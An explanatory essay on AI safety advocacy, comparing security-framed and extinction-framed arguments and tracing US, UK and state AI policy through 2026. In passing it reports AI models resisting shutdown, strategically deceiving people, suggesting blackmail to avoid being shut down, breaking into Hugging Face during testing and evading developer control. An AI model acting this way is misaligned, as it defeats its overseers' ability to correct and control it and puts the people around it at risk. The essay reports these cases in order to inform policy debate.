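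This is a serious problem for the American ranking of themes, because the researchers asked people which message would make them act but did not check whether they acted. The same test could be run on AI fairly cheaply. A campaign could show thousands of people randomly chosen advertisements about jobs, children, engineered viruses or extinction, and count how many joined a mailing list or wrote to their representative after seeing each one. The climate experiment tested an advertisement's tone, not its subject, so its results do not predict which of these subjects would lead the most people to act.

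Public support for regulating AI is widespread but has so far had little effect. According to *UK Compass*, a report based on a survey of 2,774 British adults, the public overwhelmingly favours more active regulation. The LessWrong post cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. US federal policy was moving away from regulation at the time.

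The same post compares a march with a petition. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction, drew about 300 people to its largest demonstration, in London in February 2026, while a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison is unfair to PauseAI because attending a march takes far more effort than signing a petition. A more useful difference is that the Pennsylvania residents could influence a local decision, whereas the London marchers had no vote on whether to build superintelligence.

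What people act against also matters. Those who oppose a data centre usually object to its noise, water use or effect on electricity bills. Their opposition may slow the growth of computing power, which some safety advocates would welcome, but a company can meet their demands by building elsewhere, without doing any safety testing.

### What is known about persuading legislators

None of these experiments involved officials, so they don't test the belief that officials listen more readily to talk of terrorists or China than to talk of extinction. Jason Green-Lowe's account of his meetings with congressional staff supports the belief but was not a controlled comparison. A counterexample comes from Britain, where ControlAI's small team has persuaded more than a hundred parliamentarians to back AI safety measures while talking openly about extinction.

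Trippenbach and colleagues argue that politicians respond to issues that voters rank highly, so messages about jobs and children should come first and lead to wider safety rules later. The evidence that politicians respond to voters is mixed. The LessWrong post describes a well-known study of nearly 1,800 policy questions in the United States, which found that average citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect on what the government did. The post argues that money matters most while an issue is quiet, and that voters can prevail once it starts to decide elections. That is plausible, and online child safety may be an example, but no one has shown it for AI.

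An advocacy group could test messages directly by asking every office in Congress for a meeting about the same bill, describing it to half of them as protection against bioweapons and to the other half as protection against loss of control. Political scientists sometimes run similar experiments, sending legislators letters that differ in one respect and comparing the replies. But Congress has only 535 voting members. If 10% of the offices that received one letter agreed to meet, about 19% of those that received the other would have to agree before the group could be reasonably confident of detecting the difference. The roughly 7,400 state legislators would make a much better sample, and states have passed most AI laws since 2024.

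## What did governments do with the security argument after 2024?

In 2024, American federal officials covered three dangers from AI: misuse, the theft of models by foreign governments, and loss of control. In 2025 they stopped listing loss of control among the risks to test for, while state legislators began to write it into law. Officials' decisions since 2024 are mostly public, but nobody has run a controlled test of which arguments about AI influence them.

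### The baseline in October 2024

Twelve days before the 2024 presidential election, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) told federal agencies how to handle AI as a security matter. It gave the main job to the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department office that would test frontier models before release if their developers agreed.

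His instructions on misuse were the most detailed. The institute had 180 days to test at least two models for their ability to help with hacking and with biological or chemical weapons. The National Security Agency had 120 days to build classified tests for hacking, and the Energy Department had 120 days to build classified tests for nuclear and radiological threats.

On theft, Biden wrote that foreign states almost certainly wanted to obtain American AI research. He asked the intelligence agencies to find weak points in the supply chain and told the committee that reviews foreign takeovers to consider whether a buyer would gain access to training techniques.

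The first tests covered loss of control under a drier name, "system autonomy". They had to examine whether a model could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" and whether it could automate the development of other models with dangerous abilities. Officials could therefore investigate much of what worried safety advocates without having to mention extinction.

In the memorandum, Biden also asked for tests, where appropriate, for discrimination and threats to privacy, and for guidance on models that harass or impersonate people. He wanted faster visas for AI specialists and quicker permits for data centres, and warned that the United States risked losing ground to its competitors. The memorandum included policies for both advocates who wanted testing and officials who wanted speed.

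The memorandum did not require companies to submit their models. The timing was also bad, because the deadline for the first two tests fell in April 2025, three months into Donald Trump's second term. By then he had rescinded the 2023 executive order that had called for the memorandum.

### Britain's institute drops the word "safety"

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* gives the reasons for the change and the institute's new remit.

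The institute would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) points out that this reversed a 2023 promise to study bias and misinformation. The institute expanded its work on crime with a new team that would join the Home Office in studying criminal misuse, including AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It also formed closer ties with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, and continued to test whether AI could help people with weapons and cyberattacks.

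The British government narrowed its description of the institute more than it narrowed the research. Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", which was true of its weapons tests but not of its work on bias. His announcement did not mention loss of control, but the institute's researchers kept working on it. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, which offered more than £15 million for research on keeping AI systems in line with their developers' intentions.

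*AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), which the Center for AI Policy, a Washington lobbying group, published on the day of Kyle's speech, objected to the description. The group argued that safety means preventing harm in general, including harm from faulty machines, while security usually implies an attacker. Every harm on Kyle's list has a culprit, but nobody is to blame in the same way if an AI system running a power grid or water supply malfunctions. The group compared the new focus to worrying only about an aeroplane's pilot and ignoring the safety of the aeroplane. It added that models had already deceived people strategically and resisted being shut down.

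The Center for AI Policy did not object to the name itself, and told American officials they could copy it as long as their own institute kept studying both misuse and faults in AI systems. Given the research that followed, its criticism applies more to Kyle's announcement than to the institute. But researchers are more vulnerable to a new minister's budget cuts if the previous minister left their subject out when describing their job.

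Other critics disliked the change for nearly the opposite reason. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute saw the defence partnership as a sign that the government was turning its attention to using frontier AI in the armed forces and intelligence services. AI Now thought the systems' own weaknesses made them a security risk there.

### The American institute gets a new job

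The Trump administration went further on 3 June 2025, when the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that people had long imposed censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Advocates had hoped security language would reassure Republicans, but this Republican cabinet secretary treated it as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

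He kept the security tests anyway. CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list left out system autonomy, discrimination and privacy. The words "such as" left CAISI some room to test for other risks, but "demonstrable" made it harder to justify testing for loss of control, because the evidence for that risk in mid-2025 came mostly from experiments. It would have been much easier to call the risk demonstrable a year later, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

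Lutnick also told CAISI to compare American and foreign models, track the adoption of foreign AI, and look for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems. The instructions did not mention such behavior in American models, although American developers can also lose control of their models. He also told CAISI to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, even though the office had started out as a safety tester. In September 2025 it published tests of DeepSeek's models, and Anthropic later cited the jailbreak figures from these tests in its paper on China.

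ARI welcomed the change, and MacKenzie called it a "continuation of the Institute's core mission" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a move away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie's description fits the tests for weapons and hacking, and Carvao's fits nearly everything else in Lutnick's statement. ARI also wanted the office to survive, which gave it a reason to be generous.

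### The 2025 Action Plan

In July 2025 the administration published its general AI strategy. It opened by announcing a race for global dominance and said that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards, according to the excerpt in *Noteworthy* (2025), published by the Washington think tank CNAS. The race it described was for customers and military advantage, not for artificial general intelligence.

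The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* treated regulation mainly as an obstacle. It told agencies to find and repeal rules that held AI back, and to consider a state's AI laws when deciding where to send federal money, though it also promised not to interfere with "prudent" state laws. It called for a review of the Federal Trade Commission's investigations of AI companies under Biden, and for removing references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from the government's guide to managing AI risks.

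The security tests survived this too. CAISI was to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The stated reason was that American models were ahead, so testing them would show which dangerous capabilities adversaries would soon have. A test with that purpose is closer to intelligence gathering than to a check on American companies, and it can satisfy officials even if the company releases the model anyway.

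To counter theft and smuggling, the plan asked agencies to explore chips that report their location, close gaps in the export controls on chipmaking equipment, and set standards for military data centres that could withstand attacks by the most capable foreign governments. It also recommended one firm requirement on biology, that any institution with federal research funding buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen both their orders and their customers.

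The plan did not list loss of control among the risks to test for, but it supported some of the research that might prevent it. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds speculative military technology, would start a programme on interpretability (working out why a model does what it does), control and resistance to attack. According to the plan, the unpredictability of today's systems can make it hard to use advanced AI in defence and other work where lives are at stake. Lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI thought all three of the plan's recommendations on this research would be useful for frontier AI security.

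The research programme is a small example of how security framing can widen support. Defence officials had their own reason for agreeing to fund work that safety researchers wanted. But they did not require developers to use the results, or to show before running a model that they could control it.

### State laws that name loss of control

State legislators wrote the strongest rules. Governor Newsom, who had vetoed California's SB 1047 a year earlier, signed a successor in September 2025. New York amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act along the same lines in 2026, and Illinois passed SB 315 that summer.

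California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) contains the definition that all three states now share. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
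- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades "the control of its frontier developer or user"

The third item refers directly to loss of control and appears in the same words in the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. California's legislators also mentioned loss of control in their findings, alongside hacking and biological attacks, while New York's mentioned only "capabilities that pose catastrophic risks".

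The state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they protect unreleased model weights from theft and how they manage the risk that a model used internally evades human oversight. Romney's 2024 federal bill would have required review of a model only when a company wanted to release it, whereas the state laws also cover models before release.

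*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, concludes that the three states have in practice created a national standard, since no large developer will build separate models for them. The states' laws differ mainly in enforcement.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
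| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes, with an anonymous reporting channel |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The duty to report is much narrower than the definition. A company must report the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or injury. If Chinese spies copied a frontier model and nobody was hurt, these laws would not require the company to tell the state. A company must report a loss of control only if it injures or kills someone, if the harm meets the definition of a catastrophe, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. The law exempts deception that a test was designed to provoke. OpenAI might well have had no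 duty under California's law to report the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI's models were being tested.

A company also sets its own thresholds for danger. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to check whether developers keep their promises, and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois addressed this problem with its audits. Morrison Foerster's advice for developers, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, explains that an auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not tie the auditor's payment to the result.

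None of the three states can block a model's release on the grounds that it is dangerous. The bill New York's legislators passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law has no such ban. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care, while its successor mostly requires them to describe the care they take. The final laws in both states mention loss of control more clearly than the earlier bills did, but require companies to do less about it.

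### Washington in 2026

The federal government tightened AI policy in 2026 without a new law. The president issued an executive order on classified testing in June, and officials held back some models under unpublished criteria. In *The Flood*, a commentary on AI politics, Leicht called the result "a licensing regime by executive fiat" that was harsh at times and lax whenever politicians lost interest.

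President Trump's statements on AI changed quickly that autumn. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he told reporters he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

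His administration acted more firmly than that last remark suggests. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the task force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Illinois is the only state to require audits, and its requirement does not begin until 2028.

Advocates of security framing might have predicted that the intelligence director would be in charge. Intelligence agencies have experience with foreign theft and hacking, but they work in secret, so outsiders may never learn what happens to a company that fails its audit.

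Members of Congress were meanwhile seeking a permanent law. In mid-2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. It would have enacted a federal version of the strongest state laws and given CAISI more money and authority. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development, as companies had wanted for years.

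ARI and other safety groups rejected the draft. ARI ran advertisements against Trahan that attacked the loss of state laws and, by Leicht's account, did not mention the safety measures. One ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht thought the draft's gains for safety were real and that the campaign would discourage other legislators from proposing compromises. He also understood the reasoning that public concern was growing and a later deal would be better. The groups' allies, among them trade unions and child safety campaigners, would not have traded state laws for rules about frontier models.

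In July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the co-sponsors. It called for independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments under uniform national standards. In 2024 Obernolte had joked about evil robots with red laser eyes, but he now said his bill would "protect Americans from catastrophic risk" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Saxena reported in mid-September that none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

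By early December there were three serious proposals, and none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. According to Hashim and colleagues, they differ as follows:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which would turn the administration's current practice into law.
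- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast models' abilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended, which describes the Hugging Face break-in well.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. On this evidence, the safety groups that rejected the summer draft were right that they could get better terms. But those terms are not yet law, and a divided Congress may pass nothing.

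### What explains the changes

Advocates made the national security argument throughout 2024, 2025 and 2026, but federal policy loosened in 2025 and tightened in 2026, so the argument alone cannot explain both changes. A new president explains most of the loosening. The tightening followed a jump in models' abilities, above all in hacking, which was the focus of the June order's tests. It also followed a summer of incidents in which models acted against their developers' wishes.

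Security language may have protected existing work more than it won anything new. Tests for weapons and hacking survived both renamings and the Action Plan, while work on bias did not. Kraus writes that some Republicans believe "AI safety" is often a euphemism for left-wing social policy, and cites Senator Ted Cruz, who in April 2025 accused an AI policy nonprofit of promoting safety standards that matched Biden-era censorship. Advocates who spoke only of pathogens and hackers were harder to accuse of that. But the agencies already had a duty to guard against both, and the Trump administration might have kept the tests without encouragement.

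MacKenzie, in *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, lists ARI proposals that appear in the plan, including export controls, biosecurity, research on control, and evaluations for national security risks. MacKenzie does not claim that ARI caused their inclusion. Several were also in Biden's memorandum nine months earlier, so the officials who wrote the plan could have taken them from there.

Companies had at least as much influence as advocates, and Kraus traces some of that influence to before Trump's election. In late 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding EU rules for general-purpose models, although France had proposed covering such models 18 months earlier. In between, the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million, and one of its co-founders, the former minister Cédric O, warned that compliance costs could kill the company. Kraus also thinks AI's commercial success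 made governments less willing to dwell on its risks.

American companies had more money and spent it on elections as well as lobbying. In a 2026 congressional primary in New York, one political committee spent heavily to defeat Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the state assembly, and a rival committee allied with safety groups spent heavily to support him. He lost, though Leicht notes that the winner had been the favourite from the start. Even companies that favour regulation may prefer a mild version. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release even harder to prevent.

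The state laws are the advocates' best claim to success, because some of the groups behind SB 1047 also worked for its replacement. But the laws give little support for leaving loss of control out of the argument, because California's legislators listed it beside weapons and cyberattacks and passed the bill before the Hugging Face break-in gave them an example. The legislators also had the support of an expert report that Newsom had commissioned after his veto, which probably influenced him more than any group's choice of words.

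Events have also changed the advocates' language. On 16 September 2026, two days after Trump's "hoax" remark, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute and other groups wrote to the leaders of the Senate. They cited the summer's incidents and said that the most advanced systems posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". The Action Fund's list of priorities had not mentioned systems that their makers could not control. Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, neither known for concern about superintelligence, also signed the letter.

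## Does leaving out extinction leave out the main problem?

The groups that wrote to the Senate in September 2026 had put existential risk back into their case, after a summer in which AI models acted against their developers' wishes. Other advocates had talked openly about extinction for years. They thought that campaigning for AI regulation without mentioning it would lead to rules that miss the worst danger, and that officials would stop trusting people who hid what they feared most.

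### The dilution argument

The dilution argument starts from the claim that the gravest danger is a system nobody controls. Rules aimed at terrorists and spies mostly govern who may use or copy a system. A company can check its customers, block questions about viruses and secure its model weights, and still train a model that resists being shut down. A government that hears only about enemies may also decide that it needs such a system itself, as the US-China commission did when it asked Congress for a Manhattan Project-style AI program.

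People who doubt that extinction is the main danger have little reason to object when it is left out. Someone who expects engineered pathogens to do the worst harm loses almost nothing when a bill leaves out loss of control. In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported that most AI experts saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. The break-in at Hugging Face later that year made loss of control easier to imagine, though it was far from a catastrophe.

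Legislators compromise to build coalitions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, said in its 2024 communications strategy that it feared such compromises would weaken any law meant to prevent human extinction until the law no longer worked.

The value of a partial law depends on how likely each developer is to lose control. Suppose n developers are free to build superintelligence and each independently has a probability q of losing control of it. The chance that at least one loses control is 1 − (1 − q)^n. The table shows how this chance changes if a law stops eight of ten developers.

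| Chance that each developer loses control | Risk with ten developers | Risk with two developers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 19% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 75% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 99% |

The partial law removes more than two-thirds of the risk at 10%, but only about one percentage point at 90%. MIRI's view is close to the bottom row, so it sees little value in compromise, while an advocate nearer the top row can reasonably accept one. This explains why people who share the same fear disagree about tactics, although the calculation is crude because developers use similar methods and might learn from each other's accidents.

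### Six policies and three dangers

Only some of the policies that advocates can win by talking about enemies also reduce the risk of losing control of AI. The table compares six policies with the three dangers that American officials covered in 2024.

| Policy | Misuse | Theft | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding model weights | Helps against people who would steal a model | Helps most here | Helps a little, by making escape harder |
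| Testing before release | Helps if the developer acts on the results | Shows which models need guarding | Helps only if testers look for it, and may come too late |
| Limits on training | Help somewhat, since smaller models also do harm | Leave fewer dangerous models to steal | Help most here, if they bind everyone |
| Export controls on chips | Help little | May encourage theft | Buy time, if the leader uses it for safety |
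| Liability for deepfakes | Helps against one kind of misuse | No effect | No direct effect, but a possible precedent |
| Alignment research | Could help or harm | No effect, and a stolen model may be more useful | Helps if it works and developers use it |

Securing a model's weights addresses theft and misuse by thieves, but customers can still misuse the model through the company's own service. The same security might keep a model from copying itself to another computer, but it does not stop the model from causing harm inside the company or through the accounts that customers let it use.

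The remedy depends on which danger a test finds. If a test shows that a model can help someone make a virus, the company can filter dangerous questions or sell only to approved laboratories, as Anthropic does with Mythos. But if a test shows that the model evades oversight, restricting who can buy it doesn't solve the problem, because the model is already dangerous when the company's own staff use it. Testers would need to examine it during training, and the developer would need to be willing to stop.

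Limits on training are the only policy in the table that could prevent a dangerous system from existing. They are also the hardest to justify by talking about enemies, because a government would have to accept them for itself. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft law for the United Kingdom, would bind the Crown, which includes government departments and the armed forces. Ministers would have to make developers avoid improving four abilities in systems that can use them without meaningful human direction:

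- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into serious harm
- acquiring money and other resources
- developing dangerous technology, such as biological weapons

The bill would also ban automated AI research and allow life sentences for people who try to develop superintelligence. Good intentions or compliance with a voluntary safety code would not be a defense. An intelligence agency told only about China would probably want a system that excels at hacking, which this bill would forbid anyone to build.

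Export controls do little about criminals, and they may give Chinese laboratories more reason to steal or distill American models. They slow one competitor without restricting what the leader builds. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, proposes that the United States use the same controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. The bill would also ban it at home, so slowing other countries would not simply help an American company build it first.

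A law on deepfakes may help many victims, but it could affect the risk of losing control of AI only through later laws that copied the duties it places on developers.

Alignment research deals most directly with loss of control. It could either reduce or increase misuse. Researchers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a system that reliably does what its owner wants will also do what a dictator wants, or a thief who retrains it. If alignment research succeeds, governments might also decide to build more powerful systems sooner.

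### Is it dishonest to talk about China and fear extinction?

In its 2024 strategy, MIRI complained that many people at more pragmatic organisations agreed with it in private but "in public, they say the watered-down version of the message". It thought audiences can tell when someone is trying to manipulate them.

In *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, a ControlAI staff member who has held more than 140 briefings makes a similar case. The staff member argues that advocates who change their message to please a legislator give up the chance to convince them of the real problem, and lose their trust when they hear a different version from somebody else. The staff member's advice is "Don't make arguments others can't repeat."

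There is some evidence that people distrust AI safety advocates. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (spring 2026) cites a survey of 17 AI safety experts about their movement's mistakes. Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, answered that outsiders find it hard to know how far to trust the movement's stated motives, especially when those motives lead to the same results as deliberately seeking power. But nobody has shown that advocates lost a particular vote because they hid a fear of extinction, and people also distrust them because of their donors' ties to AI companies.

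Defenders of this approach usually reply that people in politics often stress whichever true reason their listener shares. Someone who wants cycle lanes because a friend died on the road may tell the finance committee that the lanes will save money. That is not a lie, and the committee can check the sums. Similarly, a senator can judge a proposal to test models for bioweapons risks without knowing what else its supporters fear. Dario Amodei openly connected such risks to those other fears in his 2023 testimony.

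This reply works for testing and security measures but much less well for arguments about winning a race. An advocate can truthfully say that guarding model weights will slow Chinese theft. But an advocate who thinks nobody could control superintelligence, and who tells an official that safety rules will help America build it first, is helping the official pursue a goal the advocate expects to be fatal. The official would want to know that before deciding how seriously to take the advice.

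People who talk plainly about extinction can mislead too. The Inquirer describes a talk by Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. His video about an Anthropic experiment, in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down, did badly at first. After he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, based on a detail in the research paper, the video drew 10 million views. The new title gave people who read nothing else a more lurid idea of the main result.

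### Those who kept or returned to the word

MIRI wants the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In 2024 it moved most of its effort from technical alignment research to policy and communications, and it accepted that some people might stop inviting its staff to meetings. It still hoped to persuade advisers with national security experience. It also made a smaller request, that governments and laboratories prepare the controls they would need if they later decided to stop.

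The strategy included plans for "a short, powerful book" for general readers. In 2025 MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states the extinction risk outright. They met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in February 2026, according to Transformer, and seven months later he proposed a ban on superintelligence. The meeting may have influenced him, but his long campaign against the power of billionaires gave him another reason to act.

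Such blunt warnings may encourage violence. In April 2026 police arrested a man accused of throwing a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. According to the Inquirer, a Substack account in his name had posted about the book, and OpenAI's head of global affairs blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer's writer replies that decades of warnings about climate catastrophe have not led to comparable violence, and that political organising gives angry people something better to do. A single case is not enough to show whether the warnings lead to violence.

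ControlAI returned to warning about extinction after its deepfake campaign ended in June 2024. Later that year it began asking British legislators to support a three-paragraph statement. Several MPs and staff who saw a draft predicted that "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it." ControlAI (2026) reported more than 110 supporters by the end of January 2026.

In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza reports that 125 politicians had backed the campaign by 5 May, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About three people did the briefing. Of the politicians who had not already backed the campaign when they met ControlAI, nearly half did so afterwards, though people who agree to a meeting are probably more open to persuasion than those who ignore the invitation. The assessment comes from members of a group that some ControlAI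 staff founded, and they disclose this.

The campaign does not show how well extinction language works on its own. ControlAI's statement begins with the risk of extinction, but then warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and asks for regulation that the government had already promised. An MP could have signed because of the second or third paragraph. Still, the number of MPs who signed shows that the word "extinction" was much less off-putting than the MPs and their staff had predicted.

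This also differs from the security argument in Romney's bill, because the threat is the system itself. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who introduced ControlAI's bill, told the Commons that superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command". The bill defines superintelligence by its ability to defeat or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police, and so seriously damage British security.

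A commentary published by RUSI, a London defence think tank, argues that no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that nobody can control. Canadian MPs and senators have signed a statement that also combines extinction with national security, according to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*. Officials who accept this security argument have no reason to want an uncontrollable system for themselves. Advocates therefore dilute the warning when they name only human enemies, which they can avoid while still talking about security.

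### What the signatures changed in law

None of these campaigns has yet produced a law against superintelligence. Labour had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but more than a year later the government had not introduced a bill, a delay criticised in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025).

Supporters also used Parliament's other tools. In a House of Lords debate on 29 January 2026, a speaker pointed to the Warnock committee, whose 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos set a standard long before science made longer experiments possible (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In March, a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The Commons had not considered it by early May.

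Sobel introduced the ban as a bill on 8 September 2026. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it and to seek an international agreement. The government refused, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The bill was due for its next debate on 13 November, but Pinsent Masons notes that bills from individual members rarely become law.

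*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that legislators had asked for a ban on systems that nobody can control, but ministers were "exploring" narrower action on national security risks. A government can therefore dilute the concern even when advocates state it plainly.

ControlAI also has many supporters in Parliament but little access to the ministers who decide which bills pass. lgonza and a co-writer counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

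They also compare the campaign with Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which began in 2005. Its supporters persuaded 412 MPs to sign a parliamentary motion, and the Climate Change Act followed in 2008. Around 200,000 people had written to their MPs, and most politicians already accepted that climate change was real. ControlAI collected its signatures quickly, but it started with neither advantage, and 125 signatures are far from a majority of MPs.

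In the United States, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented their ban on 23 September 2026. The bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, with prison terms of up to 20 years for offenders. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

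A ban also needs a definition that a court can apply. The Sanders and Casar bill would cover systems that match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as those able to plan the disempowerment of humanity. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The objection has some force, since models already outscore virologists on virology tests. ControlAI's definition avoids the comparison with humans, but a prosecutor would have to show that a system could defeat the state without evidence from an actual attempt.

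The state laws in California, New York and Illinois do name loss of control, but they do not forbid anyone to build a superintelligence.

### Starting from everyday grievances

An article in Transformer argues that advocates should start from concerns other than extinction. In March 2026 a San Francisco protest against the AI race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, even though many Americans were angry about AI for other reasons. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First wants to organise around jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He calls these "symptoms" of a disease, which is a few billionaires gathering unchecked power. John Sherman, whose greatest fear is extinction, says advocates must take "side roads to get to the destination". Surveys in which extinction ranks last among public concerns about AI support their choice of subjects.

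Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, fears that a popular AI safety movement would end up dropping extinction. Demands that draw a crowd, such as a moratorium on data centres, are not necessarily good policy. He thinks safety advocates' main assets are their experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular campaign could ruin both. Experiments have shown that headlines about catastrophe do not distract people from present harms, but Leicht worries that a focus on present harms will distract from catastrophe. McCoy replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and will listen to whichever organised groups turn up.

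McCoy's account of the disease also leaves out part of what worries people who fear extinction. If the problem is that AI companies answer to nobody, voters could solve it by putting the laboratories under public ownership, run by elected officials. But a government that answers to its voters could still lose control of a superintelligence. A coalition could win everything it wanted on accountability without reducing this danger, just as a government could protect its models from every spy and still be unable to shut them down.

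Advocates can try to cover both subjects in the same document. The Future of Life Institute, which called for a ban on superintelligence in autumn 2025, later organised a declaration with headings that included "Keeping Humans In Charge" and "Accountability for AI companies". Labour unions, Sanders, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, endorsed it. The Inquirer points out that such allies do not necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears.

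Sanders's bills show how the two concerns can call for different policies. In June 2026 he proposed a public wealth fund, paid for by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, and in September he proposed the ban. A worker who fears losing a job to AI could benefit from the fund whether or not the ban passed, and the fund's income would depend on the companies' continued growth.
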